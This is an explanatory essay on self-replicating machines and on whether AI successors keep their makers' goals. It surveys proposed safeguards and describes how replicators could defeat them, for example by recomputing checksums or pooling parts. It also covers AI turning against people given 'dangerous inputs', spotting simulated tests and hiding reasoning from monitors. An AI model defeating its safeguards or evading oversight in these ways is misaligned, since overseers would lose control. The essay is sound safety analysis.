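In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) divide the history of these ideas into work on three kinds of machine. Standard-replicators only make copies of themselves. Evo-replicators can also evolve. Maker-replicators manufacture other things as well as copies, and their designers usually try to prevent evolution. Von Neumann's machine is both an evo-replicator and a maker-replicator.

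In a theological argument from 1802, the clergyman William Paley imagined an early standard-replicator, a watch that contained the tools for making another watch. He argued that the first watch would still need a designer, and he considered only exact copies. Later writers hoped such machines could repair and replace themselves on journeys to other stars, which would take too long for any single machine to survive.

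The idea that machines might evolve followed soon after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. He thought machines would treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, as long as machines depended on them for fuel, repairs and reproduction. But he also foresaw machines that could reproduce by themselves, and he recommended destroying every machine before it was too late.

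Two years later Butler took a more hopeful view, describing machines as extra limbs that had made people more capable. He returned to the danger in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which quotes a treatise arguing that people keep improving machines because it is profitable, and that the machines benefit like parasites. In that case selection works through the market, and no machine has to build another on its own.

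The economist Alfred Marshall was more optimistic about what selection would produce. In a talk in Cambridge around 1867, he described a learning machine that made slightly varied copies of itself. The copies best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and last longest. He thought their descendants might evolve cooperation, sympathy and even moral character. In 1879, the novelist George Eliot had a character imagine machines that replaced humanity and did everything people do, but without consciousness.

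Selection would favour Marshall's sympathetic machines only if sympathy helps them make copies. A robot that needs a neighbour's help to lift its offspring's heavy parts may gain by helping in return, but one that can lift everything alone may gain more by stealing the neighbour's parts.

Interest in maker-replicators grew after von Neumann. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants" that would live on air, water, soil and sunlight, multiply along seashores, and be harvested for their materials. He thought they might take as little as five to ten years and $50–70 million to develop. To be worth the money, the plants would have to double in number faster than an investment at compound interest. Moore advised against letting an artificial plant evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics".

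Even very simple machines could be dangerous if they multiplied unchecked. The engineer Eric Drexler warned in 1986 that artificial plants with leaves no better than solar cells could crowd out real ones (quoted in Freitas and Merkle). Taylor and Dorin add that machines able to evolve, even without much intelligence, might form their own ecosystem and deprive living things of materials, energy and space.

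Taylor and Dorin don't expect this from large robots any time soon, mainly because such robots would be hard and expensive to build. They consider malicious or runaway software the most pressing risk. In 2020 they knew of no serious scientific work on machines that design their own successors, but the Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives have since begun such work in software.

### Keeping replicators from evolving

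Engineers have proposed several ways to let machines reproduce without letting them evolve or spread. Most of these either remove one of the conditions for selection or make the machine depend on something people control.

One way to steer self-reproducing robots is to have a central computer broadcast each step to them. The robots store no description of themselves, so they have none to pass on. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, whose nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. The robots can be smaller and simpler, and their operator can quickly switch them to a new product.

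Robots controlled by a transmitted signal stop working when the signal stops. A robot on Mars might have to wait more than 40 minutes for a reply from Earth. NASA's 1980 team suggested that a machine able to reproduce in unpredictable surroundings would probably need some ability to reprogram itself, which would undermine the safeguard of external control. Anyone who took over the transmitter would also control every robot at once.

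People can also withhold an essential part, such as a processor. Freitas and Merkle recommend using such vitamin parts along with broadcasting. As described earlier, deliveries must then grow with the number of robots. The method's weakness is that selection and design both favor robots that need fewer of the withheld parts. If processors are scarce, a variant that needs half as many can make twice as many copies. A design program set to increase production will also search for ways to do without them, so the redesign that most speeds up a factory's growth could also remove its safeguard.

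Checking the description for errors removes variation. For example, a robot can calculate a 64-digit binary number from its description and compare it with one calculated from the copy. A good check of this kind misses about one random error in 2^64, or 1.8 × 10^19. If a billion robots each made one faulty copy a year, one would get past the check about every 18 billion years.

Random errors in the description are therefore a manageable problem. But a robot with a broken checker could pass on changes, and one that skipped the check would also copy slightly faster. The check doesn't stop a robot that deliberately changes its description and calculates a new number to match. Exact copying also prevents useful changes. Freitas and Merkle expect evolvable hardware to gain abilities faster than "centrally-planned machinery", and admit that this will tempt people to allow evolution.

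A fourth safeguard is to give no robot a complete description. Ten robots might each carry a tenth of it, so that an escaped robot couldn't reproduce alone. But losing any one of them would stop the other nine from reproducing, unless there were spare copies. The robots could also defeat the safeguard by pooling their tenths, or by working out the missing parts from one another's bodies. Von Neumann thought it would be hard to copy a machine by inspecting it, but in the 1970s Richard Laing designed a simple simulated machine that reproduced this way.

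Freitas and Merkle argue that a safe replicator should be simpler than von Neumann's, since a machine can copy itself without being able to build everything else. They also suggest describing it with a blueprint that lists every part rather than a step-by-step recipe, where a change can alter the whole machine. Drexler thought that mechanical replicators would be so brittle that making one evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal". That brittleness offers some protection against accidents, since most random changes would break the machine, but less against machines that understand their own design and can avoid such changes.

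Freitas and Merkle called for a legal ban on physical replicators that aren't inherently safe. The Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up in 2017, call for strict controls on AI systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves.

### Whether successors keep their makers' goals

Machines that redesign themselves can't rely on exact copying, because redesigning means changing their own description. People would have to rely on each successor to pursue the goals they gave the first machine.

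There is some reason to expect a machine that is good at pursuing a goal to pass that goal on to the machines it designs. A robot whose goal is to keep a warehouse dry, for example, would serve that goal badly by building a successor that ignored leaks. But the machine also has to know how to pass the goal on, and the goal has to be the one people meant.

In a 1957 story by the scientist George Price, which Taylor and Dorin retell, an inventor wants his robots to be altruistic and cooperative but can't turn these qualities into explicit goals. Instead, he gives them simple goals, such as finding fuel and repairing themselves, and lets them work out others from experience. Some start torturing and killing other robots. If robots like these were good at designing their successors, they would reliably pass on the wrong goals.

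Training can also change a goal without anyone noticing. Suppose engineers train a robot to stop when its supervisor tells it to, and the supervisor wears a yellow vest in every session. The robot may learn to obey the supervisor or anyone in a yellow vest, since both rules produce the same behaviour in training. A successor trained on records of this robot's behaviour could learn either rule, even if the original robot had learned the right one.

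If each successor has a 99 percent chance of keeping a particular goal, and nothing restores a lost one, the goal has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten generations but only a 37 percent chance of lasting a hundred. As with the robot arms, comparing every generation with a fixed outside standard could stop errors from building up. For goals, that standard would have to include a record of what people originally wanted and a way to test whether a new machine still pursues it.

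Testing can find many failures, but no number of passed tests rules out a rare one. Suppose a robot does something disastrous in one of every million encounters with people. A company that tests 10,000 encounters has a 99 percent chance of seeing no disaster. If a billion such robots each have one encounter a day, they will cause about 1,000 disasters a day.

Some situations are also too dangerous to test. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI could succeed if it turned against people "dangerous inputs". Developers can check that a system follows instructions when it has no such opportunity, but they then need its good behaviour to carry over to situations where it does. Testing with a simulated opportunity may help, unless the system can tell that the opportunity isn't real.

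*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some encouraging evidence that machines can help correct one another. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train other language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and used the scores to improve it.

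The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The result on larger models matters most here, because a successor may be larger than its maker. But people already knew how to measure all ten failures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls it "enormously challenging" to measure the success of such research, as opposed to common failures.

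Using a test to choose among successors can favour those that are merely good at passing it, just as a search for robot bodies can favour those that exploit errors in the simulator. A separate test that played no part in the choice is more likely to reveal this, but it loses that advantage once the company starts using it to choose as well.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that training meant to give Anthropic's models good goals and character "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results on the ten failures, since good behaviour can carry over to a similar test or a larger model but not to a very different situation. A machine that designs its successors would probably meet many situations it wasn't trained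 for.

It is also getting harder to tell what a model is trying to do by reading its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thoughts, so his team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, hopes to calculate how often a model would fail, even if it has never failed in a test. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to record the structure that training adds to a model, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. In the yellow-vest example, such a method might find the wrong rule inside the robot before the robot met a supervisor in a blue vest. This is still a research plan, and the estimate would depend on an accurate description of the situations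 the robot will face.
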